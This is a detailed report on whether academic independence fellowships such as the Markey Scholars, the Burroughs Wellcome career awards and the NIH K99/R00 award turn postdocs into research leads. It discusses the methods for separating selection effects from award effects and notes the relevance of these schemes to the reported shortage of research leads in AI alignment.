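# Academic independence fellowships: do they produce research leads, and what carries over to AI alignment?

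## What an independence fellowship is, and how its effect can be measured

An independence fellowship is an award for a researcher who has trained under a supervisor and wants to lead their own research. Governments, universities and private foundations run such schemes under many names, and the sums and conditions vary widely. Examples include the K99/R00 award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research; the European Research Council's Starting Grants; and the Sloan Foundation's Sloan Research Fellowships. Funders generally hope that money, time or recognition at the right moment will turn a capable junior researcher into a research lead, meaning a person who sets a research agenda and directs others in carrying it out.

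It is hard to tell whether independence fellowships produce research leads. Fellows tend to do well, but the selection committees were looking for people who would do well without the award.

### From doctorate to principal investigator

In most laboratory sciences, a career starts with a doctorate, several years of research under a professor. A postdoctoral post, or postdoc, follows, which the NIH and the National Science Foundation defined in 2007 as a temporary period of mentored, advanced training towards research independence. Those who complete this path become principal investigators (PIs), who hold the grant and answer for the group. A PI is the academic form of a research lead, a role that also exists in companies and non-profit institutes. In the United States, a new PI usually has a tenure-track post, a university job that can become permanent after a review, usually within about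 seven years. The university provides a start-up package of money, space and equipment. In biomedicine, an R01, the standard NIH research project grant, is the accepted sign that the new group can operate independently.

Most postdocs work on questions that someone else won the funding to study. *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025) reports that research grants paid for 62% of US postdocs in 2023, while traineeships and fellowships paid for only 14%. It also shows that the path to a faculty job has become more crowded. US universities reported 18,101 postdocs in 1979 and 68,500 at the peak in 2019, though better counting explains some of the rise. Full-time science and engineering faculty grew by 88% over roughly the same four decades.

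Postdocs' odds of getting a faculty job fell accordingly. *Static pay, shrinking prospects fuel neuroscience postdoc decline*, a feature in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, reports that nearly 72% of recent US biomedical postdocs held tenured or tenure-track posts in 1976, while about 26% of life-science postdocs land faculty jobs today. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite a lower estimate, 17%, for all scientists who enter a postdoc. The two recent figures differ in field and method, but both are far below 72%. The Transmitter's *Securing the academic pipeline amid uncertain US funding climate* reported that tenure-track openings in psychology and related fields fell sharply in 2025.

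Posts are scarce, and hiring committees and grant panels also want evidence of independent work, which a postdoc on someone else's grant has little chance to produce. The National Research Council's *Bridges to Independence* (2005), a report on new investigators in biomedicine, called the move from postdoc to independent scientist perhaps the hardest step in a research career. Its committee complained that new investigators had to show preliminary results as strong as those of researchers who already had funding. At the time, four to seven years passed between a researcher's first faculty job and first NIH R01 grant.

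People in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as humans intend, are interested in these fellowships because they report a shortage of research leads. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains junior researchers for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many described organisations that could not take on newcomers because they had too few senior people to supervise them. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) contrasts that scarcity with the 2,000 to 2,500 people due to finish junior fellowships in 2026, and warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) offers some contrary evidence. Its list of the profiles that leaders of AI safety organisations found hardest to hire names chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin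 speakers and Europeans who know AI, but not research leads. The shortage is best read as a strong impression among people who hire researchers, since none of these sources measures its size.

### What a scheme can offer

A funder can help a postdoc become independent in several ways. A salary awarded to the fellow, rather than paid from the supervisor's grant, lets the fellow drop the supervisor's project. Money for staff lets the fellow hire a student or a technician and practise directing other people, which postdocs otherwise rarely do. The funder can also provide time, either as extra years or as protected time, which is working hours that the host promises to keep free of teaching, administration and other people's projects.

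A fellowship gives its holder status with people who cannot judge the work themselves. For example, a hiring committee that doesn't know a candidate's subfield can still recognise the name of a selective award. The fellow is also free to choose a topic and, in some schemes, to take the award to another host institution, which is called portability. The host institution is the body that employs the fellow and supplies space, salary, equipment or legal standing. Some schemes also give the fellow a claim on a permanent post, either through a tenure-track job from the first day or the promise of a review for one.

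A bridging award begins while the holder is still in a supervised post and continues into the first independent one, so the holder already has funding when looking for a job. The National Research Council thought such awards might help postdocs start their own line of work early, gather preliminary data and take more risks, but it described the evidence for this as anecdotal and limited.

Real schemes offer several things at once, and an evaluation normally measures their combined effect. Suppose an award pays a salary, buys equipment and carries a famous name. Even if an evaluation shows that the award helps its holders, a funder with a tenth of the budget would not know which of the three to copy.

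### Selection effect and award effect

The selection effect is the part of winners' later success that would have happened without the award, and the award effect is the part the award caused. The two are easy to confuse, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100 people apply for a fellowship that has no effect on whether they become PIs. Fifty are strong applicants, 60% of whom will become PIs, and fifty are weaker, 20% of whom will. The committee selects well and funds nine strong applicants and one weaker one.

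| Group | Strong | Weaker | Expected PIs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 winners | 9 | 1 | 5.6 | 56% |
| 90 others | 41 | 49 | 34.4 | 38% |

Winners lead by 18 points even if the award has no effect, because the committee chose more talented applicants. If the award also raises each winner's chance of success by 10 points, winners succeed 66% of the time and lead by 28 points. A funder who attributes all 28 points to the award overstates its effect almost threefold.

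In general:

*winners' lead = (winners' result − what the same winners would have achieved without the award) + (what they would have achieved without it − losers' result)*

The first bracket is the award effect, and the second is the head start that selection gave the winners. Both brackets include the result the winners would have had without the award, which nobody can observe, so every study design is a way of estimating it.

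### Five ways to guess what winners would have done anyway

The easiest design is to follow the winners and count how many become PIs. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a US foundation, did this for its bridging award, and the National Research Council reported that nearly all eligible holders had tenure-track posts. That is far better than the odds for an ordinary postdoc, but the holders already had better odds when they were selected. In the invented example, tracking would show that 56% of winners became PIs, but not that the award contributed nothing to that figure. A low figure would be more informative, because a scheme cannot be producing many PIs if few of its holders ever become one.

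**Comparing with rejected finalists.** Rejected applicants at least wanted the same career as the winners and met the same entry rules. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* (Bredella, McGroarty and colleagues, 2022) compared promotions, grants and publications between people who won a two-year Harvard award and unsuccessful applicants from 2008 to 2018. Such a gap measures the award's effect only if the rejected applicants were as promising as the winners. Rejected finalists come closer to meeting this condition than the full pool of rejected applicants. If the invented committee had shortlisted 15 strong and 5 weaker applicants before choosing its ten, the rejected finalists would succeed at a rate of 44%, and the winners' spurious lead would shrink from 18 points to 12. Some lead would remain because the committee would still favor stronger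 applicants when choosing among the finalists.

In practice, funders keep scores for every applicant but usually learn outcomes only for those they fund. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) discusses this gap in the evidence on peer review at length. Strong applicants who are rejected also often win something else, so the study ends up comparing the award with the next-best award.

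**Matching** pairs each winner with a non-winner who looked similar beforehand. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (2024), a study of a Canadian research programme, paired each member with one similar researcher based on career stage, then productivity, then collaboration habits. Exact matches are hard to find when there are many traits, so evaluators often use the recorded traits to estimate each person's probability of winning (the propensity score) and pair people with similar probabilities. Pion and Cordray (2008) used this method in *The Burroughs Wellcome Career Award in the Biomedical Sciences* because the fund had set out to pick "the best and the brightest".

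Matching assumes that the recorded traits capture everything that influenced both the committee's choice and the applicant's later career. But committees read proposals and letters that never reach a database. Suppose that in the invented pool 40 of the 50 strong applicants and 10 of the 50 weaker ones have long publication lists, and that the committee judges strength directly and ignores the lists. Matching on publication lists then cuts the spurious lead from 18 points to about 11. The rest remains because the committee saw differences in strength that the lists don't capture.

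An evaluator who has the committee's ranking can use **regression discontinuity**, which compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. If the committee cannot tell its tenth choice from its eleventh, the two have equal prospects, and the award caused any jump in later success at the line. This is plausible because reviewing is noisy. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out under a different draw of reviewers.

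The method also requires awards to follow the ranking cutoff. If officials can skip a high-ranked applicant for a lower-ranked one they prefer, funded and unfunded applicants differ in ways the ranking does not capture. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an NIH training award for postdocs, concluded that regression discontinuity does not fit many science-funding schemes and calls for caution. Even where it fits, it estimates the effect only on borderline applicants, and the highest-ranked applicants may gain more from the award, or nothing.

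To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 50% success rate and a 40% one at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs nearly 400 people on each side of the funding cutoff. A scheme that makes ten awards a year, perhaps five of them to people near the cutoff, would take almost eighty years to fund that many. Including people further from the cutoff enlarges the sample but makes the two groups less alike. An evaluation of a small fellowship can therefore find no statistically significant effect even when the fellowship has quite a large one.

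**Difference-in-differences** compares changes in outcomes, while the other designs compare levels. Say winners published three papers a year before the award and five after, while losers went from two to three. The winners' lead grew from one paper a year to two, so the estimated effect is (5 − 3) − (3 − 2) = 1 paper a year. This removes any fixed advantage the winners had. The estimate is valid only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the award. That condition fails when committees prefer candidates whose output is already accelerating, because it would probably have kept accelerating without the money.

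Evaluators can partly check this by looking at the years before the event. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) gives a clear example from NIH-funded laboratories. For staff of labs with a single R01, the yearly estimates are close to zero in the five years before the grant expires and clearly negative from the year it expires. This makes parallel trends more believable but doesn't prove that they would have continued. For fellowships, the design is limited because it needs an outcome that exists both before and after the award. No applicant was a PI beforehand, so it can estimate effects on papers or citations but not directly on whether someone became a research lead.

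A funder could avoid much of this guesswork by drawing lots among applicants it considers equally good. Wang notes that New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards funding in one of its schemes by lottery after reviewers have screened the applicants.

### What the usual outcomes miss

Even a perfect study design can only estimate a fellowship's effect on the outcome the evaluator chose to measure. The most common choice is whether fellows get a faculty post, which depends on vacancies as much as on the person. The same fellow would have had much better odds in 1976 than now. This measure also counts anyone who leads a team in a company, a government laboratory or a non-profit as a failure.

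An R01 is a closer measure, since its holder has persuaded a panel to fund their own project. But only the NIH awards R01s, and they come years after the fellowship. Later grants also partly reflect the fellowship's prestige because of the Matthew effect, the tendency of early recognition to bring more recognition and funding independent of merit. A winner may get two more grants simply because the award made their CV more impressive.

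Some researchers use author lists to identify leaders instead. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (2026) counts a physicist as a PI after three papers as last author, the place that many laboratories reserve for the head of the group. This is a rough measure of whether someone directs others, but it doesn't work in fields that list authors alphabetically, where the last place depends on surname.

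The most direct measure of the other half of the job, setting the agenda, comes from Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*. They sorted the papers of more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics into topics, then computed the share of each mentee's topics on which the mentor had never published. A mentee with four topics, two of them new, scores one half. Citation impact was highest at a moderate distance from the mentor and lower at both extremes. An evaluator who judges fellows by citations will therefore tend to mark down those who moved furthest from their supervisors, who are arguably the most independent. The pattern is a correlation among scientists with at least 20 papers each, so it leaves out people who moved away from their mentor's topics and soon left research. The measure also doesn't show whether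 anyone else came to work on the new topics.

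## The Markey Scholars and Burroughs Wellcome awards: the first bridging awards

The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust, an American foundation for basic medical research, ran one of the first bridging awards. It committed almost $60 million to 113 Markey Scholars, chosen between 1985 and 1991. The trust had to spend all its money within 15 years, so it could make larger awards than a permanent foundation with the same endowment. In 1984 its trustees asked two meetings of biomedical scientists where the money would help most. The scientists repeatedly pointed to young investigators, who struggled to move from a postdoc to an independent career and found little NIH money designed for that step.

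### How the Markey award worked

Scientists needed a nomination from a medical school, university or research institute. Each institution could nominate at most four people in the first year and six in each year after that, so every candidate had already been through a review at their own institution. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006), institutions nominated 1,154 people over the seven years, and about one in ten became a Scholar. The trust aimed to give half the awards to people with PhDs and half to people with medical degrees.

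A PhD scientist became eligible at the start of the second or third postdoctoral year. The award then paid for two more postdoctoral years and the first five years in a faculty post. Physicians could have three postdoctoral years. The trust required its first three classes to spend at least one more year as postdocs, during which they could change laboratories but not start their own. It dropped the rule after several Scholars protested. However, *The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust Scholars Program* (Isaacs, 2006) reports that only 6% of Scholars found the extra year a burden, while 51% thought it a good idea and 41% said it made no difference to their plans. Those who liked it used the time to finish experiments, collect pilot data for NIH applications and look for a job.

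Each Scholar got a salary and a research allowance. Under the original schedule, the allowance was $15,000 a year during the postdoc and rose to $60,000 in the first faculty year, when a new laboratory needs the most money. It fell back to $15,000 by the fifth, when the trustees expected Scholars to have other grants. A full award totaled $570,000 to $711,000. The trust funded the person rather than a project, so Scholars could change direction with little paperwork, and they could take the money to another university if the selection committee agreed. They had to spend at least 90% of their time on research, though Isaacs gives about 75% for physicians.

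The selection committee reviewed each Scholar when they took up a faculty post and again about two years later, looking for signs of independence. One reviewer complained that a Scholar entering their third year as faculty still published mainly as a member of a group. Another worried about a Scholar who had not yet applied for a national grant. The committee ended two awards for lack of progress. Scholars also lost their funding if they moved to industry or became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical scientists.

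### The people who almost won

The National Research Council compared the Scholars with two groups of unsuccessful nominees, and the quality of that comparison depends on how the selection committee rejected them. The committee's chairman and vice-chairman first removed nominees they thought uncompetitive. Two members then read each remaining file, and each of the ten members listed four favourites. The full committee discussed everyone on those lists and voted. The evaluators called nominees who lost this vote "top-ranked candidates", and those who passed the first screening but never reached the vote "competitive candidates".

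Top-ranked candidates make a promising comparison group because their scores in the final vote were very close to the Scholars', and the selection committee reportedly thought of the two groups as "peas in a pod". The scores might have supported a regression discontinuity analysis, though a weak one. Because of the quota, physicians sometimes won with lower scores than PhD scientists who lost, so an evaluator would have to analyse physicians and PhD scientists separately, with fewer than 60 winners in each group.

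A larger problem is that the evaluators lacked data on most of the candidates who didn't win. They had data on all 113 Scholars, but on only 63 of the 177 top-ranked candidates (36%) and 64 of the 209 competitive candidates (31%). Candidates whose careers had gone badly may have been less willing to send the evaluators a CV. If so, the comparison groups look more successful than they were, and the Scholars' true lead is larger than the published one. The true lead could also be smaller, if the busiest and most successful candidates ignored the request.

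### What became of the Scholars

The National Research Council followed careers for about ten years after the postdoc. It counted the years to tenure and to a first R01 from the start of the faculty post.

| Outcome | Scholars | Top-ranked candidates | Competitive candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to tenure | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Years to first R01 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| NIH grants in ten years | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
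| R01 grants in ten years | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Median articles in 14 years | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Mean citations per article | 86 | 55 | 43 |

Scholars were clearly faster than both groups to reach tenure and to win a first R01. The median Scholar published only slightly more than the median candidate, but the Scholars' papers received far more citations. This citation lead appears in all five yearly classes with citation data, so it doesn't come from one exceptional class. However, the figures for some classes are based on very few people, and the first class includes only two top-ranked candidates.

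The evaluators reported inconsistent figures for where the candidates ended up. Their table shows 60% of the Scholars in academia working at top-tier universities, compared with 24% of top-ranked and 10% of competitive candidates, but their text gives 34% and 26% for the two candidate groups. The Scholars therefore led top-ranked candidates by either 36 or 26 percentage points, a large gap either way.

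The evaluation's tenure figures are also inconsistent. Its table shows that all Scholars in academia had been promoted and tenured, compared with 63% of top-ranked and 57% of competitive candidates. That leaves about four in ten candidates without tenure, but the text gives the share as about a quarter. The text probably counts only the assistant professors, who were 28 of the 104 candidates in academia, and leaves out another 13 in posts such as instructor or adjunct professor. The National Research Council's summary also reports no difference in total NIH grants between Scholars and the comparison groups, but this is true only of the top-ranked candidates.

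### Faster careers, but not more grants

Top-ranked candidates received no Markey money but won almost exactly as many NIH grants as Scholars did. Competitive candidates won far fewer. The number of grants a person won therefore seems to have depended mostly on qualities the selection committee could already see. The evaluators took the top-ranked candidates' record as evidence that the committee was good at spotting strong researchers.

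The award also did not visibly keep more people in universities. About ten years later, 77% of Scholars worked in academic institutions, compared with 87% of the top-ranked candidates for whom the evaluators had data. Eleven of the 26 Scholars outside academia were at research institutes, so this is hardly a failure, but one would expect the Scholars' percentage to be higher than the candidates' if the award had rescued many academic careers.

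The evaluators were mostly comparing Markey money with the next-best award, because two-thirds of the top-ranked candidates had postdoctoral support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute or a private non-profit foundation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the award had no effect. Scholars in the later classes often said they would have won something equally good if the trust had turned them down. A similar award might do much more for someone with no alternative.

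The award is more likely to explain part of the gap in speed. Scholars said that the money paid for the pilot data behind a strong R01 application, and the committee pressed them to apply. Longer training doesn't explain their lead, since time spent as a postdoc did not differ significantly between the groups. The lead is specific to the R01, as time to a first NIH grant of any kind also didn't differ significantly (3.5, 4.1 and 3.9 years). One candidate credited their survival to an R29, a smaller NIH grant for new investigators. Candidates may have needed such a starter grant first, while Scholars already had starter money and could apply directly for the R01.

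Contacts may have helped Scholars get jobs at top universities as much as the money did. Eight of the ten original committee members worked at institutions that the evaluators later classed as top-tier. Many Scholars said that committee members, or speakers at the trust's annual conference, had invited them to apply for jobs. At the conferences they also met members of NIH review panels. A funder who offered the same money without the conference might not get the same placements. The committee may also simply have preferred candidates whom top universities would have hired anyway.

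The Markey award seems to have sped up the careers of people who would mostly have become PIs without it, and perhaps helped them into better universities. This conclusion is tentative because so many candidates are missing from the data. Part of the difference between winners and losers may also come from harm that rejection did to the losers. One candidate, used to steady success, said that losing the Markey "took the wind out of my sails".

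### Were the Scholars already independent?

The evaluators interviewed Scholars and candidates 10 to 12 years after they had applied. Of the Scholars, 61% said they were already independent when they received the award, meaning they could devise their own experiments. The figure was 53% for top-ranked candidates and 38% for competitive ones. These answers rely on distant memories, and people with successful careers may remember themselves as more independent than they were. Taken at face value, though, the answers suggest that the committee selected people who already had some of the independence the award was meant to develop.

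The award mainly gave those Scholars the means to act on their own ideas. Many used their own salary and supply money to run a "lab within a lab" while still in their supervisor's group. Candidates usually had fellowships that covered their salary but little or nothing for supplies.

Devising experiments is also only part of a research lead's job. The evaluators' closest measure of how far people went on to direct others is laboratory size. Among the PIs in academia, 13% of Scholars had groups of five people or fewer, compared with 33% of top-ranked and 42% of competitive candidates. Groups of 11 or more were run by 37% of Scholars and 39% of top-ranked candidates. The award may have helped some people build a medium-sized group instead of a small one, but it does not seem to have produced more large groups than the top-ranked candidates built without it. The numbers are small, with only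 33 top-ranked PIs.

### Did they take more risks?

Very few Scholars changed their research direction after winning, but many said the money and time gave them the confidence to try riskier work. One recalled that many Scholars published little as postdocs because they were trying new things. Another said five years of support made it easy to choose research that would otherwise have been very hard to fund. Several candidates described the opposite. One top-ranked candidate said years of scarce funding had made his generation conservative in its grant proposals, and that it had remained so.

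Nobody measured how risky the research was, and successful scientists are likely to remember the risks that worked out. Selection could also explain some of the contrast. One competitive candidate realized while writing the Markey application that they could not come up with anything innovative, and the committee presumably noticed when applicants lacked innovative ideas. A Scholar called the winners "blue chip investments" who would have done well regardless, and suggested that funders should also look for mavericks.

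Whether physicians kept their medical licences is better evidence than what people said about risk. At the time of the interviews, 50% of Scholars with an MD and 44% of those with both an MD and a PhD still had an active licence, compared with 88% of physicians in the candidate groups. Several candidates hinted that they kept the licence for security or extra income, while some Scholars said the award had let them skip a residency, the clinical training that follows medical school. Long, secure funding seems to have made it easier to give up a fallback career, though some of these Scholars may have been more committed to research from the start.

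The award's length and portability also helped couples. About 30% of Scholars said its flexibility made it much easier to find jobs for both partners. A similar share of candidates reported serious trouble doing so.

The committee admitted in the evaluation's final chapter, *Conclusions and Recommendations* (National Academies Press), that it could not separate the effect of the award from the effect of selection. It still called the programme a success and urged other funders to copy it. The Scholars did well, but the evidence for copying the programme is weaker than that recommendation implies.

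### Burroughs Wellcome copies the design

The Burroughs Wellcome Fund was a small corporate foundation until 1993, when the Wellcome Trust gave it $400 million. In 1995 it used part of the money to start the Career Awards in the Biomedical Sciences, modelled on the Markey award. Each award paid $500,000 over five years, with up to two years in a postdoc and the rest in a faculty post. Holders had to spend at least 80% of their time on research. *Burroughs Wellcome Fund Evaluation Strategy* (Ionescu-Pioggia and Pion, 2006) reports that the fund received 175 to 200 applications a year and accepted 10.7%.

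The fund tracked the 126 winners whose awards began between 1995 and 1999. By 2003, 97.6% had tenure-track university posts, and another 1.6% had equivalent posts at the NIH. The winners had spent an average of only 1.2 years of the award as postdocs, and 70.4% had an R01. *Bridging postdoctoral training and a faculty position* (Pion and Ionescu-Pioggia, 2003) reported an earlier count, with 77% of the same cohorts in tenure-track posts at research-intensive institutions. The later figure is higher, probably because more winners had finished their postdocs by then and because it includes all universities.

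Award holders who had an R01 got it at an average age of 37.1, compared with 42 nationally. This comparison overstates the difference, because nearly 30% of award holders did not yet have an R01, and any who won one later would raise the average. The national figure has no such cut-off, so it includes people who took a long time to win one.

Most holders surveyed said that the award had helped their careers. In Pion and Ionescu-Pioggia's survey, 95% said that it had helped their job search, 70% that it had shortened the time needed to find a post, and 82% that it had made them better able to attract research funds. In figures that the National Research Council published in 2005, 84% said that it had helped them develop an independent research programme and 69% that it had allowed risky or novel work. Although holders can say how they used the money and may know that an interviewer asked about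 the award, they cannot know what job they would have found without it.

### Winners against rejected applicants

The fund therefore commissioned a comparison of all 781 people who applied between 1996 and 1999, divided into winners, applicants rejected after an interview, and applicants rejected without one. The evaluators used existing records of jobs, NIH grants and publications rather than a survey, which was cheap and largely avoided the missing-data problem in the Markey study. The tracking study and the comparison together cost $90,000, while the fund had spent about $107 million on the awards.

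Ionescu-Pioggia and Pion described three levels of success: a faculty post; a faculty post and an R01; and both of these plus a paper in a top journal. The higher levels matter because almost every winner got a faculty post, so the award could have had a large effect on that outcome only if many rejected applicants didn't get one. The evaluators also analysed physicians and PhD scientists separately, and where possible adjusted for differences such as months of postdoctoral training and the quality of the training institution.

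In 2008, Pion and Cordray reported that winners did better than rejected applicants at getting a faculty post, competing for an R01 and publishing in prestigious journals. They tried both conventional adjustments and propensity scores, but concluded that removing all the effects of selection was "nearly impossible". Even with nearly complete records, they could not say how much of the lead the awards had caused. The remaining bias most likely favours the winners, so the adjusted lead is probably larger than the awards' effect.

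Another of the fund's awards, the Career Award at the Scientific Interface, supports people who trained in physics, mathematics, computing or engineering and moved into biology. A more recent preprint by Sekhon, Scott and colleagues, *Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of BWF Interdisciplinary Postdoctoral to Faculty Transition*, compared its holders with rejected finalists, applicants who never reached an interview, and a random sample of NIH K99/R00 holders. The award's holders had higher federal grant rates and more grant money than all three groups. Sekhon, Scott and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that the award invigorates young investigators' careers.

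Comparing the Burroughs Wellcome awardees with the two groups of rejected applicants raises the same selection problem that Pion and Cordray could not solve. The K99/R00 holders are a more interesting comparison, since they had also won a competitive award. But because that was also a bridging award, the result can't show whether a bridging award is better than none. It may mean that the Burroughs Wellcome scheme is better than the K99/R00, or only that scientists with quantitative training attract more federal money than the average K99/R00 holder, whatever award they hold.

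The fund still uses this design. Its page on *Career Awards at the Scientific Interface* offers $560,000 over five years to cover the end of a postdoc and the first three faculty years. That is only 12% more than the 1995 award, although US prices have roughly doubled since. Physicians can get more. *BWF announces 2025 Career Awards for Medical Scientists* (2025) lists 13 winners of $700,000 each. The fund's guidance for the *Career Awards for Medical Scientists* requires holders to have 75% of their time for research, with no exception for surgeons.

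### From two foundations to the NIH

Government advisers endorsed bridging awards long before anyone had tested them against a comparison group. In 1998 a National Research Council committee on careers in the life sciences recommended "career-transition" grants for senior postdocs and cited the Markey Scholars as its model. The following year the NIH began a set of transition awards, the K22, but its institutes ran them under different rules. Of the 12 institutes with active K22 awards in 2003, only four let holders do the postdoctoral part outside the NIH's own laboratories.

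In 2005 the National Research Council's *Bridges to Independence* proposed replacing the K22s with 200 awards a year, each worth $500,000 over five years. It took the amount and length from the Burroughs Wellcome award but loosened two of the foundations' conditions. Applicants would not need a sponsoring institution, and award holders could spend as little as 50% of their time on research, so that universities could still ask new staff to teach or see patients.

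It also changed the scale. The Markey trust chose about 16 people a year and Burroughs Wellcome about 25, whereas 200 awards would reach roughly a quarter of everyone entering a tenure-track post in biomedicine. Even if the foundations' awards worked as well as their admirers believed, they went to a much more select group. A larger scheme might help more, because it would reach people with fewer other offers, or less, because more of its holders would struggle even with the money.

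The NIH responded with the Pathway to Independence award (K99/R00) and planned 150 to 200 awards. It did so before the National Research Council had published its comparison of Markey Scholars with unsuccessful candidates, and almost three years before Pion and Cordray reported that they could conclude little about cause and effect.

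## The NIH K99/R00 award: money that follows a postdoc into a faculty post

The NIH launched the Pathway to Independence award in 2006 as a government version of the bridging awards that Markey and Burroughs Wellcome had run. K99 and R00 are the NIH's codes for the award's supervised and independent phases. Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues, in *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*, counted an average of 234 awards a year between 2008 and 2021, somewhat more than the NIH had planned. The awards cost up to about $250 million a year.

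The award is also easier to win than the awards it was modeled on, which accepted about one applicant in ten. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the National Cancer Institute, the part of the NIH that funds cancer research, approved an average of 20.8% of applications a year.

### How the two phases work

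A postdoc applies together with a supervisor and the institution that employs them both. The NIH (2025) requires the applicant to be in a supervised post and have no more than four years of postdoctoral research experience. Parental leave and purely clinical training generally don't count towards the four years, and the NIH adds a year for childbirth. Applicants don't need to be US citizens or permanent residents.

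In the K99 phase, the holder gets up to two years of salary and research money while still working under a supervisor. Each NIH institute sets its own amounts. NIH's *Table of IC-Specific Information, Requirements and Staff Contacts* lists standard salary caps from $60,000 a year at the institute for arthritis and skin diseases to $100,000 at several others, and research allowances from $20,000 to $50,000. The holder must spend at least 75% of their work time on research and career development, or 50% for surgeons.

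During this phase the holder looks for a tenure-track or equivalent post, and the supervisor must help. The R00 phase begins only if the holder finds one, normally by the end of the K99 period, and the NIH approves both the post and the holder's progress. The hiring institution then submits a budget, and the NIH pays up to $249,000 a year for up to three years.

That sum has to cover the holder's salary and the institution's overheads as well as the research. At a university that adds 60% to research costs for overheads, the holder would have roughly $156,000 a year left for salary and research. Still, a candidate who brings up to $747,000, part of which goes to the university's overheads, is cheaper to hire than one who brings nothing. The NIH designed the R00 partly to make holders more attractive to employers.

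The rules exclude people who become independent too early. Applicants must make a convincing case that they need at least one more year of supervised work. Anyone who takes a faculty job before the NIH issues the K99 loses both phases. This can easily happen, because a postdoc who applies in June can't start the award before the following April. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute is stricter. Its K99 holders must give up the award and can't move on to the R00 if they apply for an independent NIH research grant during the supervised phase.

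Excluding such people makes sense because someone who already has a faculty job probably needs the award less. The Markey trust did not exclude them, and many of its Scholars said they were already independent. But the NIH rule makes some postdocs choose between an early job offer and the award, and gives others a reason to delay applying for grants.

To apply the rule, the NIH lists signs of independence in its announcement: a start-up package, dedicated research space, the right to hire staff or supervise graduate students, and eligibility to apply for NIH grants as a PI. These all concern resources and formal rights rather than who chose the research question.

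The application separately requires applicants to explain how their research will diverge from their supervisor's. The supervisor must state in writing which parts of the project and, where relevant, which materials the applicant may take to a new job. This addresses a common source of conflict before the postdoc leaves, while the supervisor still has a reason to be generous.

### How many holders reach the second phase?

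Woitowich and colleagues give three different figures for the share of K99 holders who go on to an R00, and their data yield a fourth.

| Share | How it is calculated | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 2,701 R00s ÷ 3,456 K99s awarded through 2021 | Counts recent holders as failures while they still have time |
| 81.8% | Each year's R00s ÷ the previous year's K99s, averaged | Compares different groups of people |
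| About 89% | An earlier version of the yearly ratio | Includes R00 holders whose K99s are missing from the data |
| 89.1% | 2,701 ÷ (2,701 + 329 holders from 2019 or earlier who never converted) | Slightly too high |

The 78% figure underestimates the share of holders who eventually receive an R00. Of the 755 holders without one at the end of 2022, 426 had received their K99 in 2020 or later and might still have converted later.

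The yearly ratio is hard to interpret because an R00 that starts in one year may follow a K99 from two or more years before. Suppose a funder makes 200 awards in one year and 220 two years later, and every holder converts after exactly two years. The ratio in the later year is 200 ÷ 220, or 91%, although the true conversion rate is 100%. The ratio therefore understates conversion when a scheme is growing.

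The published figure of about 89% is too high because of a mistake. When a reviewer asked about it, Woitowich and colleagues replied that they had included 141 R00 holders who did their K99 phase in the NIH's own laboratories. The public database lists those people's R00s but not their K99s, so including them increased the numerator but not the denominator. The corrected average is 81.8%, but the final paper's abstract and introduction still give 89%.

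Excluding the holders who still had time to convert also gives 89%, but the match is a coincidence. That calculation isn't quite fair, because it excludes recent holders who hadn't converted yet but keeps those who had. A fair one would use only K99s awarded by 2019. Woitowich and colleagues don't give that total, but it can't be more than 3,030, so the rate can't be above 89.1%. If the NIH made 300 awards in each of 2020 and 2021, well above its average, the rate would be 88.5%. The paper's discussion section gives 302 non-converters instead of 329, which would raise the estimate by about a point.

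So nearly nine in ten K99 holders reached the second phase before their time ran out. Similarly, Schmidt and colleagues found that 89.8% of the cancer institute's K99 holders from 2007 to 2017 had applied for an NIH research project grant as a principal investigator by 2022. Most of the rest had taken a job in industry, moved abroad or failed to find a tenure-track post. Some people the NIH counts as non-converters may therefore be leading research at a company or in another country.

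### Does moving help?

Woitowich and colleagues also report separate conversion rates of 93.9% for holders who moved to a new institution and 69.4% for those who stayed. These rates don't show that a postdoc should move, because a holder becomes a mover or a stayer only by taking a faculty post, which is also what triggers the R00. A holder who never converted therefore belongs to neither group.

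To calculate the two rates, Woitowich and colleagues must have divided all K99 holders, including those who never got a post, into movers and stayers. If they had instead divided each group's R00s by all K99s, the two rates would add up to the overall rate of about 82%, but they add up to 163%. The paper doesn't explain how they assigned people to the two groups. Perhaps they counted people who never converted to an R00 as stayers, since the K99 institution was the last one on record. That would lower the stayers' rate simply because of how the group was defined. Either way, we can't tell from these rates whether moving improves a postdoc's chances of getting a post.

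The share of successful holders who moved to another institution is easier to interpret. It was about 70% in the scheme's first four years and about 80% from 2013 onwards. Staying was most common at the private institutions with the most NIH money, where 36% of the R00 holders hired had been postdocs at the same institution, compared with 18.5% at less well-funded public institutions.

### A few training centres, many employers

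K99 holders are concentrated at a few institutions. Through 2022, Stanford had 237, more than the 134 institutions with the fewest K99s combined. The median institution had four. Among institutions with any K99 holders, the 24 best funded had 45% of the K99s but only 32% of the R00s, so the scheme moves researchers from a few rich training centres to a wider set of employers. No institution had more than 60 R00 holders. Historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) had no K99 holders, and only two holders took their R00 to one.

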